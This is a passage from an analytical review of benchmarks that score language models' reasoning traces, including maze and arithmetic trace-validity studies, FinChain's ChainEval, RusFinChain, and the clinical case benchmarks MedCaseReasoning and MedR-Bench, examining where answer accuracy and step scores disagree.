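|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 35.1% | 50.1% | 4.8% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal | 35.0% | 49.7% | 3.8% | 51.9% |
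| Depth-first | 21.8% | 30.8% | 17.9% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0% | 2.5% | 96.0% | 26.0% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.2% |

The model trained on correct traces nearly always wrote a valid trace when it solved a maze of the kind used in its training. It did so less reliably on unfamiliar mazes. It solved only 25 of the drunkard's-walk mazes, and 24 of those solutions followed an invalid trace.

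The model with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it found more paths than the model with correct traces on every test set. Its 1.5-point lead on the Wilson mazes could easily be chance, but its lead on the drunkard's-walk mazes, 26.0% against 2.5%, is too large to be chance. Scoring the traces would rank the two models in the opposite order from scoring their answers. Models trained on Searchformer-style mazes showed the same pattern, and it held when Stechly and colleagues repeated the training with new random starting weights.

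Another experiment shows how a rank reversal can develop during training. Stechly and colleagues swapped a quarter, half or three quarters of the training traces, then applied reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with correct answers more likely. The results below are for Wilson mazes.

| Training traces swapped | Correct paths, before and after | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
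|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7%, 82.5% | 84.9%, 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8%, 87.9% | 81.2%, 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0%, 91.2% | 30.3%, 13.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models ranked in the same order on both scores. Afterwards the two orders were exactly opposite, and the model with the most correct paths had by far the fewest valid traces. Its training rewarded only answers, so invalid traces were not penalized.

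In the paper's repeat run on Searchformer-style mazes, the column for trace validity among correct paths probably gives correct paths with valid traces as a share of all mazes. Its figure is slightly below the accuracy figure on all five test sets (42.6% and 43.3% on Wilson). If so, about 98% of the correct paths on Wilson mazes had valid traces, and validity did not collapse, although the reported figures seem to show a large drop, for instance from 89.0% to 42.6% on Wilson.

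"Invalid" also covers very different failures. A later breakdown covered all responses, right or wrong, from models trained on correct traces. In about a third of them, the checker stopped at a line it could not parse, which could be a formatting slip or nonsense. In another 7% to 8%, the trace followed the rules of A* but the path did not agree with the trace. In these cases, the model may have searched correctly and then given an answer that did not come from the search.

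### From small models to large ones

Researchers can use small models trained on a single kind of puzzle to prove that correct answers and valid traces do not always occur together, but not to estimate how often the two diverge in a large language model, which has learned from varied text and reasons in ordinary language. Stechly and colleagues claim only that the intermediate text need not have a meaning that people can interpret, though it may.

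They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times larger, on traces written in English. Swapped traces lost their advantage, giving lower accuracy than correct traces on all five test sets and lower accuracy than no traces on four. On depth-first mazes, for example, the model scored 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with none and 76.6% with swapped ones. Stechly and colleagues stress that swapped traces still brought a large gain over the original model, which solved almost none of these mazes. But training on the paths alone brought as large a gain, so the improvement can't be credited to the swapped traces. The other finding held for the larger model. On drunkard's-walk mazes, only 33.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on correct traces had a valid trace.

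Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the test on school arithmetic. The paper shares two authors with the maze study, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent reply. It uses iGSM, a collection of generated word problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems of up to 15 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

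| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct traces | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of those correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Accuracy, swapped traces | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Accuracy, no trace | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

As in the mazes, correct answers came with invalid traces more often as the problems moved further from the training data. But swapped traces were no better than no trace. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the unfamiliar mazes only rearrange a grid of fixed size, while the harder arithmetic needs a longer chain of calculations. The content of the trace may matter more once a problem is too long to solve without writing out the steps.

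Even so, the useful content did not have to be readable. In another experiment, they scrambled the opening sentences of each training trace, keeping the same names and numbers. None of the resulting model's traces passed the checker, but its accuracy at 23 operations was 60.1%, about the same as after training on clean traces. This result fits the proposal in *State over Tokens* (2025) that the text can carry the state of a computation regardless of its English meaning, although the experiment does not establish what caused the answers.

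The invalid traces also show how a model can reach the correct answer despite a faulty step. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 352 of these, the trace did not parse, and in one example the only fault was a capital U in place of a lowercase u. In 234 others, a step used the wrong quantity but still gave the right value. A milestone score would miss this error, because every intermediate value is right. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the effect of the mistake. Such coincidences are probably more common here than in ordinary arithmetic, since there are only 23 possible values and zeros are frequent.

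The checker tests whether a step uses the right quantities, but not whether it combines them correctly. In one case the model multiplied the right quantities in the wrong pairs and got 22 instead of 20, but the checker still accepted its trace as valid. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly from their small models to frontier systems is unwarranted.

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) provides independent evidence. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on statements of propositional logic. Some models learned to write a proof before answering "true" or "false", and others to answer directly. The proofs were in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. When Tong and colleagues replayed the models' proofs, they too found correct answers after invalid proofs.

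Writing a proof did not always make the final answer more accurate. On one family of statements that need very long proofs, models that answered directly were up to 50 percentage points more accurate than models that wrote proofs. The proof-writing models often failed to finish, although they were generally less likely to judge a true statement false or a false one true. The models that answered directly wrote no steps, so a reference-based score could not assess their reasoning.

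## FinChain: five scores for the same financial calculations

The programs that checked mazes and logic proofs accept any solution that obeys their rules. In *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), a set of financial problems, a program writes the reference solution, and a model's steps get credit only if they resemble it. The paper scores the same model solutions by final-answer accuracy, ROUGE-2 (the overlap in two-word runs), ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a new step-matching score, ChainEval. The four reference-based scores disagree with one another and with accuracy.

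### One program for the question and the solution

A FinChain template is a short Python program for one kind of problem, such as compound interest. It contains a formula for each step of the solution and a question with blanks for the principal, rate and number of years. Each run draws random values within set limits, fills in the blanks and computes every intermediate value and the answer. A model can't have memorised the answers to problems generated after its training, although it may know the type of problem well.

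Suppose a template draws $2,000, 5% a year and three years, and asks how much interest the deposit earns. Its reference reasoning could be these two steps (the example is invented):

1. Final amount = 2,000 × 1.05³ = 2,315.25
2. Interest = 2,315.25 − 2,000 = 315.25

Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT propose topics and write ten templates for each. They kept five per topic: two easy, two intermediate and one advanced. The 58 topics, drawn from 12 areas of finance, therefore have 290 templates, and each template supplies ten problems, for a total of 2,900 test cases. Ten people with training in finance reviewed the templates and corrected 29. Most faults were in units, rounding or clarity, but five templates used the wrong formula. After a joint trial on 20 templates, only one reviewer checked each remaining template, so an error the reviewer missed would appear in all ten of its problems.

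The tests covered 26 models, all since overtaken by newer ones. Twenty-five attempted the full set of problems, while Grok 4 Heavy, which cost about 50 cents a problem, attempted only 200. The prompt required every model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.

### How ChainEval turns two lists of steps into one number

ChainEval first compares every reference step with every step of the model. Let reference step i have the value aᵢ and the model's step j the value bⱼ. The values match if they differ by at most 5%:

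match(i, j) = 1 if |bⱼ − aᵢ| ÷ |aᵢ| ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0

score(i, j) = cosine similarity of the two sentences × match(i, j)

Because of the multiplication, a sentence that copies the reference but gets a different value scores zero.

The next task is to decide which steps belong together, since a model may split one reference step into three or merge three into one. ChainEval uses dynamic time warping, which, as MBZUAI's *FinChain Benchmark for Financial Reasoning* (2026) explains, comes from speech recognition, where it lines up sequences that run at different speeds. (MBZUAI is the university in Abu Dhabi where many of the researchers work.) The method builds a path of pairs that starts with the two first steps and ends with the two last ones. Each move goes forward by one step in either list or in both, so the path never goes back and never leaves a step out. If a pair costs 1 − score(i,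 j), the cheapest way to reach it costs

D(i, j) = 1 − score(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

and for m reference steps and n steps by the model,

alignment = 1 − D(m, n) ÷ number of pairs on the path

In the 2025 version of the paper, this alignment was the whole of ChainEval. The revised version, which Xie, Orel and colleagues (2026) published at a computational linguistics conference, adds the final answer, again with a 5% tolerance:

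ChainEval = 0.9 × alignment + 0.1 × answer correctness

A model might get the first step of the interest problem right but write 351.25 in the second. That value is 11% too high, so the second pair scores zero. If the first pair has a cosine of 0.9, the penalties for the two pairs are 0.1 and 1. The alignment is then 1 − (0.1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.45, and with a wrong answer ChainEval is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The table shows the same calculation for five attempts, with a cosine of 0.9 for every pair whose values match.

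| Attempt | Alignment | ChainEval | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's two steps in other words | 0.90 | 0.91 | yes |
| Simple interest: 2,000 × 1.15 = 2,300; 2,300 − 2,000 = 300 | 0.90 | 0.91 | no |
| One line: 2,000 × 1.05³ − 2,000 = 315.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | yes |
| Slip in the second step: 351.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 | no |
| Year by year: 100; 105; 110.25; total 315.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | yes |

The simple-interest attempt uses the wrong formula, but both of its values are within 5% of the reference. Xie and colleagues gave their reviewers this same mistake, simple interest in place of compound, as an example of a wrong formula. ChainEval detects the mistake on loans lasting decades, where the two formulas give sufficiently different results, but it can give full credit on short deposits.

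The year-by-year attempt is sound but scores below a solution with a wrong answer, as the other route did in the cookie problem.

### The same models under each score

The table compares four models. Accuracy comes from the 2026 version. The alignment column shows ChainEval as the 2025 version defined it, without the answer term. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answers right | Alignment (2025) | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
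|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.66% | 56.92 | 19.38 | 30.12 | 86.04 |
| GPT-5 | 82.03% | 57.07 | 28.84 | 42.77 | 88.77 |
| WizardMath | 41.28% | 21.75 | 11.66 | 20.72 | 84.78 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 32.72% | 55.88 | 4.61 | 8.09 | 83.35 |

GPT-4.1 had the most correct answers of any model on the full set, but GPT-5 averaged 12.65 points higher on ROUGE-L. The reported standard deviations are about as large as that gap, at 10.57 for GPT-4.1 and 12.91 for GPT-5, so GPT-4.1 will often have the higher ROUGE-L score on an individual problem. But the gap between the averages has a standard error of only about one point, even if we cautiously count the ten problems from each template as one observation.

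In this rank reversal, the difference in overlap is clear, but the difference in accuracy is doubtful. The lead in accuracy is about 76 problems, or 2.7 standard errors if every problem is independent. But a model will tend to solve either all ten problems from a template or none of them, depending on whether it uses the right formula. If we again count templates rather than problems, the lead is smaller than its standard error.

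GPT-5's advantage in overlap may come largely from brevity, because ROUGE-L gives a longer explanation a lower score even if every addition is true. For example, if a reference has 60 words and a model's 240-word solution contains all of them in order, recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and ROUGE-L with equal weights is 0.40.

WizardMath and LLaMA-3.1 are a stranger pair. WizardMath, a small model trained for mathematics, answered more problems correctly and also had the higher ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Only on ChainEval did it trail, with 24.33 against 53.99 in the 2026 version. Those figures already include some credit for answers, which we can remove:

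alignment = (ChainEval − 0.1 × accuracy) ÷ 0.9

This gives 22.4 for WizardMath and 56.4 for LLaMA-3.1. Xie and colleagues do not report these two scores, which are calculated here from the published figures. Removing the answer term widens the gap between the models from 30 points to 34. That is more than twice the larger of their standard deviations in the 2025 table (15.45 and 4.95), so chance does not explain the gap.

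The difference probably comes from how the two models write. Xie and colleagues noticed in 2025 that long, wordy steps tended to score higher and that some models repeated steps. LLaMA-3.1's very low ROUGE-L is what we would expect from long output. WizardMath may instead have put several calculations into one step, which lowers the score as much as it did in the one-line attempt above.

It is also unclear which LLaMA model this was. FinChain labels it "Instruct", the version trained to follow instructions, in the results, but uses the base version's name in the list of models. A base model often keeps writing after it has finished a solution, which could have lowered both its accuracy and its ROUGE score.

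BERTScore separates the models least, with averages from 83.12 to 88.77. The order within this narrow range is also questionable. MetaMath, another small mathematics model, scored slightly higher than the finance model Fin-R1 on BERTScore (84.86 versus 84.30) but far lower on ChainEval (7.93 versus 58.14), so at most one of the two metrics ranks their reasoning correctly.

Some solutions do reach the right answer through nonsensical reasoning, but a gap between answer and reasoning scores is not evidence of them, because the two scores are on different scales. MBZUAI reports that several models scored much higher for answers than for reasoning, and takes this as a sign that a model can reach the right answer through nonsensical reasoning. GPT-5, for example, got 82.03% of answers right and scored 66.57 on ChainEval, but even the flawless rewording in the invented example scored only 91.

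### Finding the steps and the answer in the text

Before ChainEval can compare anything, software has to find the steps, their values and the final answer. In 2025, Xie and colleagues used text patterns such as "Step 1:" to find the steps, and warned that ChainEval might sometimes score unrelated text. In the 2026 version, GPT-4.1 extracts the final answer and, if the patterns find no steps, splits the solution into steps.

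Comparing the two versions shows how much may depend on this. Both have results for the same five models on 200 problems, and the ROUGE-2 scores are identical, which suggests that the solutions were the same. The fourth column below is again calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Answers right | ChainEval (2026) | Alignment without the answer term (2026) | Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
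| Grok 4 Heavy | 81.0% | 65.64 | 63.9 | 61.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0% | 67.92 | 67.4 | 58.47 |
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 68.42 | 68.3 | 60.60 |
| Mathstral | 51.0% | 64.02 | 65.5 | 57.15 |
| Fin-R1 | 34.0% | 56.44 | 58.9 | 57.67 |

In 2025, Grok 4 Heavy had the best alignment of the five models. In 2026 it came fourth, behind Mathstral, a small model whose accuracy was 30 points lower. Four of the ten pairs of models changed order between the versions. Both versions use the same formula for alignment, so the new way of finding steps is the most likely cause, although other changes to the software are possible. Xie and colleagues advise against comparing these figures with those for the full set. The advice is sound, because GPT-5's accuracy on these 200 problems is 12.5 points lower than on all 2,900, too large a difference for a simple random sample.

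Extracting the answer can also cause errors. FinChain prompts GPT-4.1 to copy the last number in the solution. If a model ends with "The deposit earns $315.25 over 3 years", the extracted answer is 3, and a correct solution counts as wrong. This error is more likely when a model restates its answer in a full sentence at the end than when it stops at the number.

Formatting may also explain the low scores of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to deliberate at length before it answers. Its ROUGE-L was 12.93, against 32.85 for DeepSeek's V3.2, and its alignment in 2025 was 53.75, against 56.71. If the scored text included the deliberation, most of the words would have had no counterpart in a reference of two to four steps. Xie and colleagues also limited most models to 4,096 tokens. If DeepSeek-R1 reached the limit mid-calculation, the last number in its output would have been an intermediate value.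 Counting the outputs that stopped at the limit, and scoring only the text after the deliberation, would show how much of the gap is due to reasoning.

### What the experts saw

To validate ChainEval, Xie and colleagues took 20 problems and the solutions of five models, from GPT-5 down to MetaMath. Finance experts rated each of the 100 solutions from 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning and, separately, for the accuracy of the answer. The experts could see the reference solution while rating.

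The two ratings had a rank correlation above 0.94. Xie and colleagues conclude that coherent reasoning usually leads to correct answers. The high correlation also means that the experts saw very little of the divergence that the automatic scores show, since solutions with good answers and bad steps, or the reverse, would have lowered it. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the five models differed greatly in ability, which raises any correlation, and a rater who has just seen a wrong answer may rate the steps lower.

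The automatic scores followed the experts' ratings of the reasoning less closely.

| Score | Rank correlation with the experts' ratings of reasoning |
|---|---|
| ChainEval, 0.9 alignment and 0.1 answer | 0.655 |
| Alignment alone | 0.640 |
| Step precision without time warping | 0.604 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.469 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.434 |
| BERTScore | 0.287 |

With 100 solutions, the 95% interval around 0.64 is about 0.50 to 0.75, or wider if solutions to the same problem tend to get similar ratings. The lead is convincing over BERTScore but not over plain step precision, so these data give little reason to think that time warping improves on simpler matching. Pearson's correlation, which uses the size of the ratings as well as their order, was 0.492 for alignment alone and 0.549 for plain step recall.

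In an appendix, Xie and colleagues report trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the answer term. They kept 0.1, the lowest, which gave the best correlation on these same 100 solutions. That correlation was only 0.015 higher than with the answer left out, so the data barely support including the answer term.

That is odd, given how closely the experts' two ratings agreed. If an answer checker reproduced the experts' answer ratings, it should have predicted their reasoning ratings very well, and giving it more weight should have helped. The automatic checker's results apparently matched the experts' ratings much less closely. Reducing five grades to right or wrong loses some information, and taking the last number in the text as the answer may also contribute to the mismatch.

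The 5% tolerance came from the same data, though Xie and colleagues also cite the auditing convention that smaller deviations are immaterial. The correlation was 0.64 at 5%, 0.54 when values had to be identical and 0.59 when they could differ by 75%. A check that accepts values 75% too high can't be detecting many errors, so most of ChainEval's agreement with the experts probably comes from something other than precise values.

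In a separate audit, Xie and colleagues sorted six models' solutions to 200 problems by type of error. The shares of solutions with no error were 80.5% for GPT-5-mini, 70.5% for DeepSeek V3.2, 39.0% for Fin-R1, 34.0% for Qwen 2.5, 23.5% for Mathstral and 10.0% for Finance-Qwen. Fin-R1 ranks above Mathstral here, but Mathstral had the higher ChainEval on the full set (59.87 against 58.14) and more correct answers on the 200 problems in the previous table (51.0% against 34.0%). If the two samples of 200 are comparable, more than half of Mathstral's correct answers had errors in their steps.

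The audit depends on the reference, however, because it defines an error as a mismatch with the reference calculation. It marked one solution by GPT-5-mini wrong for computing a change as new minus old, because the reference computed old minus new. It also listed 3,592,610.3 × 1.8632 = 6,693,751.51 as an incorrect multiplication, although the product is correct. The reference total is about 6.68 million, only 0.2% lower, and the difference probably comes from an earlier step or from rounding. If such cases are common, the audit understates the share of sound solutions, most of all for models that work differently from the template.

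### Gradual thresholds in RusFinChain

A fixed 5% threshold treats a value that is 6% off as no better than one that is 600% off. *RusFinChain*, the Russian benchmark built on the same plan, replaces the threshold with a curve. For two values a and b,

δ = |a − b| ÷ the larger of |a| and |b|

value score = e^(−δ² ÷ (2 × 0.15²))

A value 5% off gets 0.95, one 15% off gets 0.61, and one 30% off gets 0.14. If either step has no value, the score is 0.5. The benchmark also drops time warping. One new score, "Fuzzy F1", matches each step with the highest-scoring step anywhere in the other solution, then averages these best scores to get precision and recall. A second, "Soft F1", averages over all possible matches with weights proportional to e^(score ÷ 0.1), so higher-scoring matches count for much more. Doing the steps in a different order doesn't lower either score.

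In the interest problem, the attempt with 351.25 in its second step got nothing for that step under the 5% rule. Under the curve, the value earns 0.79, and the attempt's Fuzzy F1 is 0.81 despite the wrong answer. The year-by-year attempt still gets almost nothing for 100, 105 and 110.25, and its F1 is 0.30, so the curve widens the wrong solution's lead over a sound one. A gradual threshold penalizes small numerical errors less, but it doesn't help a valid solution that uses different intermediate quantities.

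*RusFinChain* reports 8,100 solutions by eight small open models. The evidence for the new scores is that they track answer correctness better than the old kind of matching, with rank correlations of 0.48 for Soft F1 and 0.47 for Fuzzy F1, against 0.38 for an F1 with a fixed threshold. But that threshold was 15%, not FinChain's 5%, so the comparison did not test the original rule. The softmax setting of 0.1 was itself the one that correlated best with correct answers in a pilot of 100 problems. Correct answers are also a poor standard for a score of reasoning, because a step score that tracked them perfectly would add nothing to final-answer accuracy.

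The paper's main finding is a "reasoning gap" between an average step F1 of 0.65, with the fixed threshold, and an answer accuracy of only 29%. These two figures are again on different scales, and the tolerance was three times as wide for steps as for answers. The 29% may also be too low. One solution gave a tax of 25,705 roubles where the reference has 25,805.26, and another gave a real return of 7.78% instead of 7.44%. The paper lists both answers as wrong, although they are within the benchmark's 5% tolerance.

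Missing answers may have lowered it further. About 6% of the solutions had no final answer, and for Llama 3.2, the smallest model, the share was 22%. *RusFinChain* attributes little of this to the limit of 1,024 tokens, because fewer than 0.4% of solutions were longer than 750 words. But treating 750 words as about 1,024 tokens is a rule of thumb for English. Russian words usually take more tokens, so the limit may have cut off more solutions than this count suggests.

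The reference reasoning for the paper's sample problem contains an arithmetic error. In the problem, 50,000 roubles earn 7.5% a year, compounded quarterly, for two years. The reference step has the correct formula, 50,000 × 1.01875⁸, but gives the result as 58,123.45 instead of 58,011.08. Perhaps someone typed the sample by hand, since running the code should not produce such an error. The difference is only 0.2%, so a model that calculated correctly would lose almost no credit.

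## Clinical cases: matching the reasoning that doctors wrote down

FinChain's references come from formulas, but in medicine the reference is usually an expert's account of one patient. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model also needs to know which other diseases could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis) and what rules them out. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took reference reasoning from case reports, which are journal articles about individual patients, and checked how much of that reasoning appeared in the models' own.

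### From a case report to a list of reasons

Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 open-access case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". They used a language model, o4-mini, to divide each report into the facts known before the doctors had a working list of possible diagnoses, the reasons for and against each one, and the final diagnosis. They instructed the model to include every alternative diagnosis in the article and to support each reason with a quotation. After automatic quality filters, 14,489 cases remained. The test set has 897 of them, chosen because the doctors explained their reasoning well.

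To score a model, o4-mini searches the model's reasoning text for a statement equivalent to each of the doctors' reasons. Step recall is the share of those reasons it finds, averaged over cases. Wu and colleagues did not compute step precision, because a case report need not list every valid reason.

Four board-certified physicians reviewed 100 of the cases. They found the extracted reasons faithful and clinically relevant in 93%, and the diagnosis faithful to the article and reasonable to infer from the facts in 92%. A physician also reviewed 89 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 84.

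Those checks show that the judge can usually tell whether a reason is present, but they don't show that the text around it is sound. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with Wilson disease (a disorder of copper metabolism) and a liver transplant developed psychosis. Before settling on schizophrenia, the doctors ruled out a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and substance use or another illness. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the benchmark scored three out of three. But it also ruled out transplant rejection from missed doses because tacrolimus levels were low. Missed doses would lower those levels, so the argument is backwards, and recall cannot penalise the error.

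### Diagnoses and reasons, model by model

Each model attempted every case ten times. The table shows each model's accuracy on a single attempt, the share of cases it got right at least once, and its recall.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in ten | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.0% | 64.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 27.2% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
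| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 38.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| m1-7b-23k | 15.5% | 29.1% | 49.5% |

The most accurate model, o3, has no recall score because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning. Among the others, the two large models score highest on both accuracy and recall. Among the four small models, single-attempt accuracy and recall give opposite orders for five of the six pairs. The clearest reversal is between MedReason-8B and m1-7b-23k, whose confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure.

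Wu and colleagues found that, across models, recall correlated with accuracy (0.71) and with the length of the reasoning text (0.79). A longer text is more likely to mention a given reason, and with so few models we cannot separate that effect from ability.

How attempts were chosen for scoring may also inflate the first correlation. For each case, the judge read a randomly chosen correct attempt if there was one, and otherwise an incorrect one. More accurate models therefore had more correct attempts scored. If correct attempts mention more of the doctors' reasons, this alone would make recall rise with accuracy.

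### False statements or missing ones

Low recall could mean that a model wrote false statements in place of the doctors' reasons, or only that it left the reasons out. Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, MedR-Bench, has separate scores for these two failures. It contains 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases from reports published after July 2024. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the reference reasoning from the reports' discussion sections.

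GPT-4o also does the scoring. It first decides whether each step in a model's text adds something useful or merely restates the patient's details, repeats an earlier conclusion or is irrelevant. Steps that add something are "effective". The three scores are

efficiency = effective steps ÷ all steps

factuality = effective steps that pass a fact check ÷ effective steps

completeness = reference steps found in the model's text ÷ reference steps

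To check whether a step is factual, GPT-4o searches the web, summarises the top three pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. Factuality does not depend on the reference, so a model can get credit for a true statement that the doctors never wrote. Four human evaluators checked a sample of 100 cases for each score and found GPT-4o's decisions correct 98% of the time for efficiency, 99% for factuality and 90% for completeness (another name for step recall).

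The table covers two versions of the diagnosis task. The first number in each cell is for models that could request tests once before answering. The second is for models that had all the test results from the start.

| Model | Diagnoses right (%) | Factuality (%) | Completeness (%) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, answer text | 71.8, 89.8 | 87.2, 95.0 | 54.9, 78.3 | 95.9, 97.2 |
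| DeepSeek-R1, thinking text | same answers | 85.9, 96.3 | 67.6, 90.8 | 88.2, 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.6, 86.8 | 87.2, 98.2 | 54.5, 83.3 | 83.8, 95.9 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 66.8, 84.4 | 88.6, 96.8 | 53.4, 75.1 | 82.9, 92.8 |
| o3-mini | 65.0, 83.9 | 83.2, 94.9 | 50.9, 75.4 | 91.6, 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.7, 85.1 | 88.1, 84.0 | 66.9, 80.0 | 77.0, 71.2 |

When all the results were available, Baichuan-M1 omitted a quarter of the reference steps, which lowered its completeness, but about 97% of its effective steps passed the fact check. QwQ-32B included more of the reference steps, but 16% of its effective steps failed the check. A model that writes more can raise its completeness and also make more errors.

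DeepSeek-R1 gives the most direct evidence, because Qiu and colleagues scored both the long "thinking" text that it writes before its answer and the step-by-step summary in the answer. The summary left out at least an eighth of the reference steps that the thinking text contained, and factuality was about the same in both. DeepSeek-R1 ranks below Gemini on completeness when its summary is scored and above Gemini when its thinking text is scored, although its diagnoses are the same.

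In the table, QwQ-32B had the fewest correct diagnoses after one round of tests but by far the highest completeness, while the other four models ranked in the same order on both measures. QwQ-32B does not separate its thinking from its answer, so the judge read both. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text is about as complete as QwQ-32B's output (67.6% against 66.9%), so the reversal between these two models probably comes from comparing QwQ-32B's full text with DeepSeek-R1's summary.

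When the models received fewer test results, completeness fell for every model, and factuality fell for every model except QwQ-32B. Part of the fall in completeness was unavoidable because some reference steps cite results that the models never received. The fall in factuality is more worrying because a model could have left out claims it had no basis for.

Even at a factuality of 95%, about 23% of texts with five effective steps would contain at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.95⁵). Because the web search tests each step against general medical knowledge, a true textbook statement may also pass when it doesn't apply to the patient.

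In the treatment cases, between 94% and 97% of effective steps passed the fact check, but no model got more than 31% of the plans right. QwQ-32B again had the highest completeness (77.7%) and the lowest accuracy (20.9%). Accuracy is less certain here because more than one treatment may be acceptable. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's grading on 84% of treatment plans, compared with 96% of diagnoses.

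### Reasons written after the diagnosis

Doctors already know the diagnosis when they write a case report, and they choose which parts of the workup to discuss. Wu and colleagues accept that diagnostic reasoning is subjective, and describe recall as agreement with patterns in clinicians' reasoning rather than with a single gold standard.

A reference written after the diagnosis is known can include reasons that nobody could have given at the time. In one sample case from MedCaseReasoning, a woman with a breast lesion was finally diagnosed with sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer. The facts given to the model end with her decision to have the breast removed. Both reference reasons distinguish this cancer from others by the appearance or staining of its cells, which the facts do not include. The model could name the other cancers but could not use these findings to exclude them. The case passed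 the filter even though the filtering instructions prohibited reasons that depend on withheld findings.

A model's accuracy also depends on how much of the workup it sees. DeepSeek-R1 got 32% of diagnoses right on MedCaseReasoning in one attempt and 90% on MedR-Bench with all results supplied, although both benchmarks draw on the same archive. MedCaseReasoning cuts off each case before the doctors had a working list of possible diagnoses, while MedR-Bench can include the test that settled the diagnosis.

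In one MedR-Bench case, a young man had displaced lenses in both eyes and mutations in the ASPH gene. These mutations are a hallmark of Traboulsi syndrome, so a model can go almost directly to the diagnosis. The reference reasoning first excludes two other syndromes, Marfan and Weill–Marchesani. A solution that skips those exclusions is a valid alternative, but it scores lower on completeness.

DeepSeek-R1 did rule out both syndromes, on the grounds that the patient had no cardiovascular or metabolic abnormalities. Qiu and colleagues criticised this step as not strictly factual, because the absence of such abnormalities is not enough to exclude either syndrome. But the reference contains a similar argument, that Marfan syndrome is unlikely partly because the aorta was not enlarged, and the case summary has no information about the heart. A step much like one in the reference could therefore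 raise the completeness score but lower the factuality score.

Despite these flaws, the steps are worth having. Qiu and colleagues describe a case in which o3-mini correctly diagnosed a vulvar leiomyoma, a benign tumour, without definitively excluding a Bartholin cyst. The model gets full marks for final-answer accuracy, but a doctor would still have to rule out the cyst before relying on the diagnosis.

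Sometimes the missing reason is the most important one. In a case of adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness, m1-7b-23k diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever. The doctors had rejected that infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the fever rose, but the model's text did not mention this. Recall weights this reason the same as the exclusion of Marfan syndrome in a patient whose gene test already indicates another diagnosis, although a doctor would give the rash more weight.

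The reasoning steps can also contain a better answer than the one the model gives. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians annotated 200 reasoning texts from 40 rare cases. The paper reports a 68.6% rate of "reasoning-to-output mismatch", in which the correct diagnosis appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

### Training on the doctors' reasons

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on the reasons in MedCaseReasoning's training set. Each model first rewrote the lists of reasons as continuous text, so that the text would not include knowledge from a stronger model. After fine-tuning, both accuracy and recall rose in all three models.

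| Model | Right on one attempt, before and after | Recall, before and after | Right at least once in ten on NEJM cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 24.8%, 30.3% | 40.7%, 52.2% | 29.5%, 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1%, 27.8% | 45.1%, 48.5% | 21.2%, 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4%, 24.9% | 32.4%, 48.6% | 12.3%, 25.2% |

Higher recall alone could mean that the models had learned a format in which the writer names and dismisses each alternative. On ScienceQA, training on the references raised overlap far more than accuracy. The clinical results provide some evidence of a wider benefit, because accuracy also rose on 302 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that were not in the training data. Wu and colleagues did not report recall on those cases.

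Llama 3.1 8B gained the most in single-attempt accuracy (11.7 points) but the least in recall (3.4 points), while Qwen 2.5 7B gained 7.5 points in accuracy and 16.2 in recall. So it is hard to argue that the models became more accurate because they stated more of the doctors' reasons. Training a model on the diagnoses alone would show how much the reasons contributed.

Accuracy can also rise while recall falls. MedReason-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained on synthetic medical reasoning. Before the new training, it was 8.7 points more accurate than Llama on one attempt, but its recall was 4.4 points lower.

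### Newer models on similar measures

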